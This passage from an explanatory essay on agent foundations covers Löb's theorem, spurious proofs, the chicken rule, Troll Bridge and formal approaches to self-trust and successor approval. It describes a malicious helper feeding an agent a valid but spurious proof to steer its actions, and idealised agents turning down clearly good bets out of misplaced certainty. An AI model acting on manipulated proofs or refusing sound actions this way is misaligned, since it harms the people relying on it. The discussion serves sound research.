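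The reader also objected that Löb's theorem applies to systems with proofs of any length, whereas the car stops at a million characters. The author conceded that a limit complicates matters, and put the chance that the technical argument was correct at about 85%. There are versions of the theorem for proofs of limited length, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes one. The paper also discusses a program that cooperates with another only if it finds a proof, at most *k* characters long, that the other will cooperate. When two copies of this program meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, yet both find the proof and cooperate if *k* is large enough. So a limit on length doesn't by itself block this kind of circular argument. Whether a million characters is enough for the car depends on how its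 system writes proofs.

### Attempts to repair the comparison

The car could have avoided this failure by reading the two arrival times off the map. The parable suggests that a designer might want a more general method because a car's arrival time can depend on its own program as well as on the roads. If the car takes left turns quickly and right turns slowly, for example, a general method would let it take that into account for itself.

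In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) mentions a compromise. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal for agents whose surroundings may depend on what they decide.) When an outcome depends only on the action taken, the agent can ask what *any* program that took FAST would get, instead of what it would get itself. Some programs do take FAST, so the question never rests on a false premise and the answers are correct. Benson-Tilsen doesn't adopt this method because the aim was to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves, and such an agent has to reason about what follows from its own choice.

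Looking for the shortest proofs first helps the agent avoid spurious proofs in the simple case, where it takes very little to prove that the ten-dollar note is worth ten dollars, but it doesn't work in general. As *Embedded Agency* points out, a spurious proof may be short too, and it doesn't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If we replace the simple world with a complicated one that provably behaves the same way, the shortest proof will bypass the complications and be spurious.

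Uncertainty does not reliably prevent this failure either. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95%. Nor is it enough for every action to have a probability above zero. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects that going right would mean it had gone insane, which would lead to bad results. If it goes left for that reason, its reasoning is flawed.

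A learning agent that always takes the five never finds out what the ten is worth. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* sums up this difficulty as "untaken actions are not observable". The usual answer is to make the agent act at random once in a while, but *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which this teaches the wrong lesson. An applicant for a security guard job has to convince an interviewer that they won't steal, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. An applicant who learned from this that theft pays, and made a habit of it, would not get the job.

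Someone could also exploit the flaw on purpose. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post, Vladimir Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT. The post describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside and follows it if it validly proves that some action is best. A malicious helper can then supply a proof that is valid but spurious. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher*, explained that the helper only has to ignore the ordinary arguments and keep looking for a spurious one. Because the agent would act on that argument and so make it true, Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists. Nesov wrote that if you take such a helper seriously, "it can argue you into doing anything at all".

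The suggester-verifier agent also takes proofs from an untrusted source, but it is partly protected because its verifier requires a comparison between the values of two actions under a fixed function. That function gives the rejected action a value whether or not the agent takes it, so the proof can't rely on an "if" statement that is true only because the agent doesn't take that action.

### Playing chicken with the universe

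Nesov's own remedy was to have the agent check, before comparing outcomes, whether its system proves that it will not take some action. If so, the agent immediately takes that action. Slepnev published the idea in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). It is now known as the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

A sound system never triggers this reckless-looking rule. If the system proved "the agent won't take FAST", the agent would take FAST and the theorem would be false.

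That is enough to prevent the failure. The map already lets the car prove "if I take FAST, I arrive at 1pm". If it could also prove S, it could prove "if I take FAST, I arrive at 3pm". Since it can't arrive at both times, it could then prove that it won't take FAST. The chicken rule would make it take FAST, so what it had proved would be false. So if the system is sound, there is no proof of S, and the car is left with the two correct arrival times.

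Slepnev's agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a given statement has a proof of any length. No real computer has one, so a real car would have to stop its check at some point, and a proof too long for the check to find might still cause trouble later.

Benson-Tilsen shows how hard it is to do without the chicken rule. He considers agents that have an oracle and go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order, keeping the first payoff they can prove. If such an agent could prove that it won't take the ten-dollar note, it could prove any payoff for taking it, so it would keep the first payoff on its list. If the list for the five starts at 5 and the list for the ten starts at 0, the agent takes the five, by Benson-Tilsen's theorem. If both lists start at the highest conceivable payoff, it takes the ten, because a proof that it won't take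 the ten would now lead it to assign the ten that highest payoff. Starting from the highest payoff has the same effect as the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result in every world of this type.

The paper still calls the rule unsatisfactory. The agent sabotages its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities.

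*two issues with playing chicken with the universe* adds another objection. Imagine an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. We might prove from a brain scan that it will picture only 5, without first proving anything about its choice. We also know that if it chose 10, it would picture 10. Assuming that it chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. This objection fails against Slepnev's agent because the two facts together prove that the agent won't choose 10, and the oracle would find that proof and trigger the rule. It could be a problem for an agent that stops its check early. The post's more general objection is harder to answer. The chicken rule blocks one particular contradiction, but it doesn't define what "if I had chosen 10" should mean.

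### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a case in which the chicken rule itself leads the agent to a bad choice. Abram Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge* as a story about an agent that wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, this means that the agent's own logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth +10 and getting blown up is worth −10. The agent can also go through the stream, which is worth 0.

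The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I do this, I get that much" and takes the action with the highest provable payoff. If no action provably pays more than taking the stream, it takes the stream. This procedure includes the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't cross would also prove "if I cross, I get +10", and the agent would then cross.

Let B be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can argue as follows:

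1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose that I cross.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing pays more than the stream. So I have a proof that crossing pays +10.
3. Together with the proof of B, this proves that I don't cross.
4. But the proof in line 2 makes me cross, and arithmetic can verify that too. So arithmetic proves both that I cross and that I don't, and it is inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
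6. This shows that if B is provable, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent now has a proof that crossing yields −10. If arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof that crossing yields anything better, so it wades through the stream instead.

One reader noticed that Demski's write-up applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The steps above avoid this by discharging both assumptions introduced at line 1 before using the theorem.

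Avoiding the bridge and getting wet isn't necessarily a mistake for this agent. To prove the bridge safe, it would have to prove its own logic consistent, and an agent that acts only on proof can't do that. Demski accepts the decision but objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if stepping onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

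Eisenstat's earlier version, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. One action pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other always pays 5. The agent takes the risky action only if it can prove that the action pays 10, and it ends up with 5. Eisenstat locates the problem in the step from "I take this action" to "my search must have found a proof", which reasons from an effect (the action) back to its cause (the search). The step is logically valid, and an onlooker who saw the agent start to take the risky action would be right to draw the same conclusion. But an agent deciding what to do needs to work out what its action would cause.

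Troll Bridge resembles the case of the car. The proof is valid and nothing in it is false, but the agent mistakenly treats a conditional statement as a prediction. Preferring short proofs doesn't help either. In Eisenstat's version with a limit on proof length, the misleading proof stays short as the limit grows. Any proof that the risky action yields 10 has to be longer than the limit, since otherwise the agent would find it and take that action.

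### When the odds are good and the agent still refuses

Demski's second version gives the agent probabilities, with probability 0 for anything that logic can refute. This might help, because an agent that weighs risks could judge that its logic is very probably consistent and take the chance of crossing. The chicken rule applies again, so the agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and stays if it gives staying a probability of 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0.

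Suppose it is provable that crossing has a payoff of −10, and the agent crosses. The agent gives provable statements a probability of 1, so it can't have crossed for the expected payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. Once again, if the statement is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore becomes certain that crossing would have a payoff of −10.

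The size of the loss makes no difference. Demski reduces it from 10 to 0.000001, and the agent still won't cross. Since crossing safely gains 10, it would be worthwhile unless the chance of an explosion were above about 99.99999%. The agent never makes this calculation, because it has already proved how crossing would turn out. Its caution could be defended when the loss was 10, but here it turns down a very good bet.

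These agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real agent does. Demski argues that an agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A reader objected that if "provable" means provable in arithmetic, an agent with limited time may cross just because it hasn't found the proof. If it means "provable by this agent within its limits", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski replied that the bounded form can be used instead under extra assumptions, but conceded that a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof.

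Experience doesn't protect the agent either. Demski considers an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly, learns from the results, and occasionally acts at random. The troll counts randomness as a dumb reason to cross too. If this agent uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved, it may cross for a long time, collecting +10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Eventually it finds the proof and refuses to cross from then on. Demski states this result without giving the full derivation.

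An agent that learns purely by trial and error can also fail here, because the troll punishes its experiments. But if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it will keep crossing. Demski doesn't count this as the same problem, because the distinctive feature of Troll Bridge is that a logical agent ends up certain that crossing is bad, whatever it believed at the start.

### How much Troll Bridge shows

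The argument depends suspiciously heavily on the agent's code. One reader pointed out that it fails if the agent crosses by default instead of staying put. Demski responded by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. That seems to restore the argument, though Demski hadn't checked the new proof in detail. But the troll's definition of a dumb reason then has to be tailored to each agent, which makes the puzzle better for exposing a flaw in a particular theory than for predicting how often the flaw would matter.

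Another reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If it can cross only by proving itself consistent, and only an inconsistent agent can prove that, then it is right to stay off the bridge. Demski compared this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects it because only poor players put their queen in danger and a poor player would bungle the rest. Demski later conceded that it can be sensible to expect more bad moves after a bad-looking one, but not when the move looks bad only because of that expectation. Demski could imagine accepting the reader's view of the agent that acts only on proof, but thought the version with probabilities was simply wrong. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory go further than the reader and say the agent is right to treat the consistency of arithmetic as something its choice controls.

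Demski doesn't claim such situations are common, and suggests that a dangerous one might involve alien superintelligences playing tricks on an AI built by humans, which "isn't exactly high on my list of concerns". Troll Bridge might also be too hard a test, in which case we would have to accept that agents are vulnerable to this kind of argument.

Even so, the chicken rule exposes an agent to the troll while protecting it from the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common.

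A third reader proposed a more human solution, in which someone generally reasonable could decide that crossing will probably be fine and then stop thinking about it. Demski objected that the agent would need a way to know when to stop. Because the misleading proof is short, the agent would have to stop early, when its thinking is least reliable.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers an agent that follows logic a little loosely, so that a proof doesn't make it fully certain. This can block the Troll Bridge argument. Demski finds this approach "worryingly unprincipled", because tightening the agent's logic would improve its beliefs but make its decisions much worse.

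## Weaker forms of self-trust that logic allows

Löb's proof needs a system that trusts itself, a self-referential sentence, the three provability conditions, and a step from "provable" to "true". If any one of these is missing, the proof fails, and an agent may be able to believe something about its own reasoning. Logicians and AI researchers have tried removing most of these ingredients. The agent may then believe something weaker than "whatever I prove is true", and what it gives up depends on which ingredient is removed.

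### Trusting a different theory

The simplest remedy is to let an agent trust a theory other than its own. Fallenstein and Soares describe a tower of theories that starts with T0, the standard axioms of set theory. T1 is T0 plus, for every statement, the axiom that if T0 proves the statement, then it is true. T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. No theory in the tower asserts its own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. All of them are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that set theory can't prove it exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to prove set theory consistent.

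An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6, because T7's extra axioms supply the missing step from "provable in T6" to "true". The T6 agent can approve a T5 agent in the same way. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T0 and can't justify another. Starting at T1000 would allow only a thousand rewrites, and Fallenstein had in mind an AI that rewrites itself billions of times. Each new version also has weaker axioms than the one that built it, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

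An earlier result by Fallenstein removes the limit on rewrites. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories, T1, T2, T3 and so on, in which each theory proves that the next can be trusted when it proves that something holds at every time t, as long as a finite calculation can check any particular t. For example, the statement could be that for every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t, provided a computer could simulate the world. An agent that uses T1 can then approve a successor that uses T2, which can approve one that uses T3, without end.

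The theories don't get stronger as n increases. If Tn could prove that Tn+1 contained all of Tn's axioms, Tn could use its trust in Tn+1 to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already found two ways to build an endless chain of agents in which each can justify activating the next. Weaver notes that no agent in those chains falls below a level of deductive power set at the start, but finds the constructions somewhat unnatural.

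The restriction to "at every time" allows safety claims such as "the login service never accepts an expired token" but excludes claims of eventual success such as "the agent will eventually repair the service". To compare plans by expected utility, Fallenstein and Soares give later rewards less weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth step is worth less than 0.001 in total. "Plan A is at least as good as plan B" then means that, at every time step, A's rewards so far plus the most that could still follow are at least B's rewards so far. The comparison at each step is a finite calculation. The weights also remove the indifference to delay that kept the earlier agent from pressing its button. Fallenstein and Soares still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

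### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

The logician Dan Willard designed systems with slightly too little arithmetic to build a self-referential sentence. Their basic operations are subtraction and division, and they express "x times y is z" as "z divided by y is x". They can prove that 3 × 4 = 12, but not that every two numbers have a product. The diagonal lemma depends on that fact, so Löb's proof doesn't work in these systems. Willard could therefore add an axiom that the system is consistent, and could prove from outside the system that the extended version is consistent if ordinary arithmetic is.

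Willard could still add to these systems any true statement that a checkable property holds of every number. But they can't include Peano arithmetic, or even a much weaker fragment of it called Robinson arithmetic, and this would hamper an agent that reasons about code. Suppose a routine compares each of n users with each of n login tokens. The natural way to prove that it always finishes is to show that it takes n × n steps, but the agent can't prove that this number exists for every n.

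The agent can assert that it is consistent, but a consistent agent can still be wrong. The assertion is an axiom, so it gives an engineer no evidence that the agent is consistent. That evidence comes from Willard's proof, which uses stronger mathematics than the agent has.

### Assertible, but not therefore true

Weaver keeps all of arithmetic and adds a new predicate, "assertible". A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Under Weaver's axioms, if A and A → B are both assertible, so is B, and if every instance of a generalisation is assertible, so is the generalisation. The axioms also include capture, the principle that if A, then A is assertible. They do not include the reverse step, from "A is assertible" to A.

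Capture resembles the principle "whatever is true is provable", which is false of ordinary provability. It is reasonable here because Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, where assuming A means assuming that one has a justification for A, and one must be able to recognise a justification as one.

Weaver starts from a system S that includes Peano arithmetic, adds the assertibility predicate and its axioms, and then adds an axiom that all of these axioms are assertible. The enlarged system can show that the last line of any of its own proofs is assertible, because each axiom in the proof is assertible and each step leads from assertible statements to another assertible statement. It therefore proves, as a single statement, that all its theorems are assertible, and it also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

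A liar sentence shows why the reverse step has to go. Let L say "L is not assertible".

1. Suppose L is true. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. This is a contradiction, so L is false.
2. Suppose we could also step from "L is assertible" to L. Since L is false, L would not be assertible.
3. But that is exactly what L says, so L would be true as well as false.

Without the reverse step, the argument ends at line 1 and is harmless. Weaver also has to give up the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, because otherwise the system would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

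To make the predicate useful, Weaver proposes that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" should permit it too. This resolves all four cases where a machine had every reason to act but couldn't. In the hardest case, the machine had proved that every instance of a generalisation was provable. It can now infer that every instance is assertible, and therefore that the generalisation is assertible, which permits it to act.

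Weaver proves that if S is sound, the machine will never prove that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency isn't enough, because if S is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the machine proves that 0 = 1 is assertible and may act on it. So the designers still need to believe that S is sound, and their rule for action replaces the step that the logic leaves out.

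Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the agent has to endorse every judgement the successor might make. Weaver's cautious solution is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. The bolder solution is a chain of agents with different standards for acting. Agent i may act only if it proves that its action will make "the goal is achieved" assertible to degree κi, meaning that "assertible" applies κi times over. Each degree is one more than the next (κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1 and so on), which lets each agent approve its successor.

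If κ1 were 7, the chain would run out just as the tower did. Weaver avoids this by never giving the κs definite values. This is consistent because ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite number of the equations, though not all of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem as it stands has a more standard solution.

### Agents that don't always know what they know

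Philosophers and game theorists use logics of knowledge and belief, in which □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that Löb's theorem creates a problem for the most popular ones. In these logics, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. The second principle, called positive introspection, has the same form as the third provability condition. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's proof applies, and the agent "knows" every statement, including false ones.

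Ahrenbach blocks the proof at its sixth line by dropping positive introspection. A weaker requirement replaces it: if the agent believes P, its beliefs must leave open the possibility that it knows P. The agent may regard any one of its beliefs as possible knowledge, but it may not assume that all of them are knowledge, because that would bring positive introspection back. A second version of the logic weakens the requirement further by applying it only to what the agent knows.

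These logics avoid Löb's theorem, but a shorter paradox still affects them. Let G be the sentence "the agent does not know G". If the agent knew G, then G would be true, and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know G. This is G itself, so we have proved G. In both of Ahrenbach's logics the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows G, which is a contradiction. Philosophers call this the knower paradox, and it doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from the axioms, but that proof doesn't cover the axioms together with a sentence like G. The argument doesn't apply to the parts of the logics that deal only with belief, since beliefs can be false.

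An agent that acts on formal proofs can't use this approach, because any system that includes Peano arithmetic satisfies the third condition.

### Trusting only short proofs

Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but a real agent can find only short ones, so it might hope to trust all proofs up to some length limit. For any particular statement P and limit, it can prove that if P has a proof within the limit, P is true. It does this by checking every proof up to the limit until it either finds a proof of P or establishes that there is none. Either result proves the claim, but the agent has to repeat the whole search.

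What the agent would like is one argument that covers every limit, and Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that this fails for much the same reason as before. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose a system proves that, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f(k) is the length limit. Then there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k. So it can have this general trust only in statements that it can prove anyway, apart from small values of k.

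The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than the logarithm of k, at least for proof systems that encode proofs efficiently. This condition exempts only proofs barely long enough to contain k, since writing down k takes about log k characters (a million takes 20 binary digits).

Critch also applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a program that defects against a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the other with 0. The proof-seeking programs described earlier cooperate only after proving that the other will. When two of them play each other, both find a proof and cooperate, as long as the limit on proof length is high enough. If p is the statement that both cooperate, a proof of p would make them cooperate, so □p → p is true, and the bounded theorem then implies that a proof of p exists. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians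 and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Unlike older programs that cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, these can cooperate even if they are written in different languages.

So an agent can prove its own success by this kind of circular reasoning, but only when finding the proof is enough to make it succeed, which isn't the case when it has to repair a login service.

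### Approximate knowledge of one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano and colleagues, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), replaced proof with degrees of belief. Under their reflection principle, if an agent's probability for a statement lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that the probability is in that range. They proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies this principle for every statement and every pair of fractions a and b.

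The strict limits keep liar sentences from causing a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 0.5". If the probability were 0.3, the agent would be certain that it was below 0.5, and so certain of G, which would make the probability 1, not 0.3. If it were 0.7, the agent would be certain that G was false, which would make the probability 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. The agent can then know its probability to any finite precision, for example that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it never learns whether it is below 0.5.

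Their proof shows only that such probabilities exist, and Demski and colleagues point out that no feasible computation produces them. The system also fails the procrastination paradox test.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies a similar idea to machines. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a machine will output, even if that machine can consult the same oracle. Normally this would be impossible, because a machine could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering some questions at random. If it gives such a machine each answer with probability 1/2, the machine also produces each output with probability 1/2, and neither answer is wrong about the odds. An agent with such an oracle can treat itself and other agents as ordinary parts of the world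 and still make rational choices.

No ordinary program can be such an oracle. The best available substitute is a program that keeps revising its answers and eventually stops changing them, but gives no sign that it has stopped. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), this works for some reflective oracles but not all. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to justify assuming that all the agents share one oracle.

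The procrastination paradox also arises here. Suppose each agent in an endless line must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. The oracle can consistently tell every agent that a later one will press it, and then no agent has to.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues describe a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a computer could run in principle. The method revises the probabilities every day as a theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of some axioms. We can think of each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 40%. The method is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited amount. If the prices never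 came to reflect some pattern that an efficient program could find, a trader could exploit it forever, so a logical inductor must eventually learn every such pattern.

Some of those patterns concern the inductor itself. It learns what its own current probabilities are, with an error that shrinks towards zero. It also learns to handle liar sentences, which are claims that would be made false by believing them. Suppose a friend with a perfect brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that "at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you were sure the claim was true, you would give it a high probability, which would make it false. When a logical inductor faces a series of such claims, its probabilities get so close to 80% that no efficient trader can tell whether they will fall above or below it.

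The self-trust theorem is about later beliefs. In full, it says

Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) · Ind( P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ ) ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[ Ind( P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ ) ]

with these meanings:

- φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are statements that an efficient program can list, and p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are probabilities that it can list too.
- f(n) is a day later than n, and working out which day takes a reasonable amount of time compared with f(n) itself.
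- P_f(n)(φₙ) is the probability that the inductor will give φₙ on that later day, and Eₙ is its expectation on day n.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Ind is a softened test of whether the later probability exceeds pₙ. It is 0 up to pₙ, rises in a straight line over a short interval of width δₙ, and is 1 beyond that.
- ≳ means that as n goes to infinity, the left side minus the right side has a lower limit of at least 0.

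Suppose φₙ says that the nth patch in an endless series is correct, and pₙ is always 0.95. Suppose also that the inductor expects the softened test to come out at 0.2, which roughly means a 20% chance that it will later be more than 95% sure of the patch. Then its current probability that both things will happen, that it becomes that sure and the patch is correct, must be at least about 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. This means that if it learned today that it would later be more than 95% sure, it would become at least about 95% sure now, even if it had thought the patch was probably bad.

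This is the probabilistic counterpart of □P → P, with "I will be confident of P" in place of "I will prove P". The theorem uses a softened test because a sharp one would make it false. Suppose φₙ is the sentence "on day f(n) my probability for this will be below 0.5". If the inductor learns that the later probability will be at least 0.5, then φₙ is certainly false, and the inductor should give it a low probability. When the inductor knows its later probability only approximately, it can't correct that probability in this way, and the theorem holds. A blog post described earlier left open whether a reasoner slightly unsure of its own calibration could escape Löb's argument. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can do so with this approximate form of self-trust.

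A logical inductor also comes to trust its axioms, if they are consistent. It learns to expect that they won't lead to a contradiction within a million steps, or within any number of steps that a program can specify. But it never becomes certain that they will never lead to one, because the axioms can't prove this, and its probability for any statement they can't prove settles below 1.

All of this holds only in the limit. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the inequality always holds to within that margin, but the theorem doesn't specify which day, and it can't. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we ruin its beliefs on day 23, for instance by setting every probability to 0, or even if we ruin them on each of the first billion days. So an engineer who knows only that an agent is a logical inductor can't conclude anything about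 how reliable its beliefs are today, or about the one patch it is about to write.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that their algorithm's properties hold "with poor convergence bounds" or only in the limit, and that it uses its resources inefficiently. They also point out that it doesn't make decisions. With a decision rule added, an agent that relies on logical induction can still refuse to cross at Troll Bridge.

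### Best guesses that stay open to revision

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes another kind of reasoner, which makes uncertain estimates where it can't find a proof. Unlike a proof checker, which can't assess a statement without a proof, this heuristic estimator would always give a best guess based on the arguments it had been given so far, and would revise the guess when given a new one. Its basic method is to treat two things as unrelated until an argument shows a connection.

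For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Together, the known connections between the two statements raise this estimate by only about 30%.

For such a reasoner, "my conclusion is probably right" would mean "I know of no argument against it", which is a much weaker claim than soundness. The reasoning in the example, applied to x and x + 1, gives infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes with probability 1. This is wrong, because one of any two neighbours is even and 2 is the only even prime. Christiano and colleagues explain that the estimator's probabilities account for bad luck but not for the chance that it has missed a connection. They also expect that a valid new argument will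 sometimes make an estimate worse. The estimator is still hypothetical. They list six properties that a good one should have, and in 2022 they knew of none that had all six.

### Which successors an agent would leave alone

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting a successor if it wouldn't prefer to modify the successor when given the chance. This definition doesn't require the agent to prove that the successor's conclusions are true. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves to keep them.

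Their agents maximise expected utility and are updateless, meaning they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. One version chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If its utility depends only on how it behaves, this agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves rewriting itself, because for any such plan there is one without rewriting that leads to the same behaviour. But this agent makes all its decisions in advance, so it never has to trust its later selves to make any.

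A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time and can't foresee exactly what it will do later, so it may coordinate poorly with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press at the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and would have reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove a theorem by assuming that such cases never arise, but then the agent trusts itself only because we have assumed that it chooses well.

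In their best theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. It knows the rule will select each later action, but not which action, and concludes that it has nothing to gain from interfering. The theorem still needs strong assumptions. Each rewrite can change only the agent's response to a single situation. The agent must also judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

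Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle here because the argument never infers that a statement is true because it is provable. But the expected utilities come from the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that is wrong about the login service may accept a successor that is wrong in the same way.

Demski and colleagues would like to prove a similar theorem for agents that use logical induction, but they face two problems. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The inductor's later belief states are also too big for its earlier states to have any beliefs about. They describe Sam Eisenstat's unpublished idea for handling the size problem, and conjecture that a theorem is achievable.

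| Route | What the agent may believe | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Descending tower | What its successor proves, one level down, is true | A fixed number of rewrites |
| Ascending sequence | Its successor is right about what holds at every time | No such trust about what will eventually happen |
| Willard's arithmetics | Its own system is consistent | It can't prove that all products exist |
| Weaver's predicate | All its theorems are assertible | No step from "assertible" to "true" |
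| Ahrenbach's logics | Any one of its beliefs may be knowledge | It may not know what it knows, and the knower paradox remains |
| Bounded proofs | A proof under one particular limit can be trusted | It must repeat the search, and a general argument fails |
| Probabilistic reflection | Its probabilities are what it thinks, to any finite precision | No feasible computation |
| Reflective oracles | Correct odds for machines like itself | An uncomputable oracle that all agents share |
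| Logical induction | Its later confidence is a good guide to the truth | Holds only in the limit, with no date |
| Heuristic estimator | Its best guess stands until a new argument appears | Nobody has built one with all the desired properties |
| Updateless agents | It has nothing to gain from changing its successor | Strong assumptions about its later choices |

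## What a correct proof about an agent leaves out

Suppose the engineer assumes that the coding agent's reasoning is sound, which the agent can't prove for itself. The agent then proves that the patched login service rejects every expired token. The theorem is true of a mathematical description of the service, but the real service can still fail in three ways.

The specification may not express what the engineer wanted. A patch that rejects every token, expired or not, satisfies the specification here, but then nobody can log in. The model of the world may also be false, as in the earlier example of an axiom that gave the wrong lifetime for login tokens. The machine may not run the program as the model describes, because the compiler mistranslates the code or the memory runs out.

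McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, used an airport control program to show what a proof can cover. The program receives requests to land, puts the aeroplanes in order, and clears each one after the previous one has left the runway. Whether it gives the right instructions for the inputs it receives is a mathematical question about its text, but safe landings also depend on the sensors, the radio, the obedience of the pilots, and the absence of aeroplanes that aren't using the system. Proving that the aeroplanes will land safely would therefore require a mathematical theory of pilots and aeroplanes. McCarthy likened specifying the program's instructions to commanding someone to do something, and specifying safe landings to getting them to do it.

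### Fetzer's objection and the replies

McCarthy was responding to a dispute that the philosopher James Fetzer had started with *Program verification* (1988). Fetzer argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, so we can prove things about it, but a program makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. We can learn how physical things behave only from experience, he said, and experience never gives certainty. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

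In *Editorial Process Verification*, a furious letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They said that people who verify programs don't claim an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made that claim. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and said the point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

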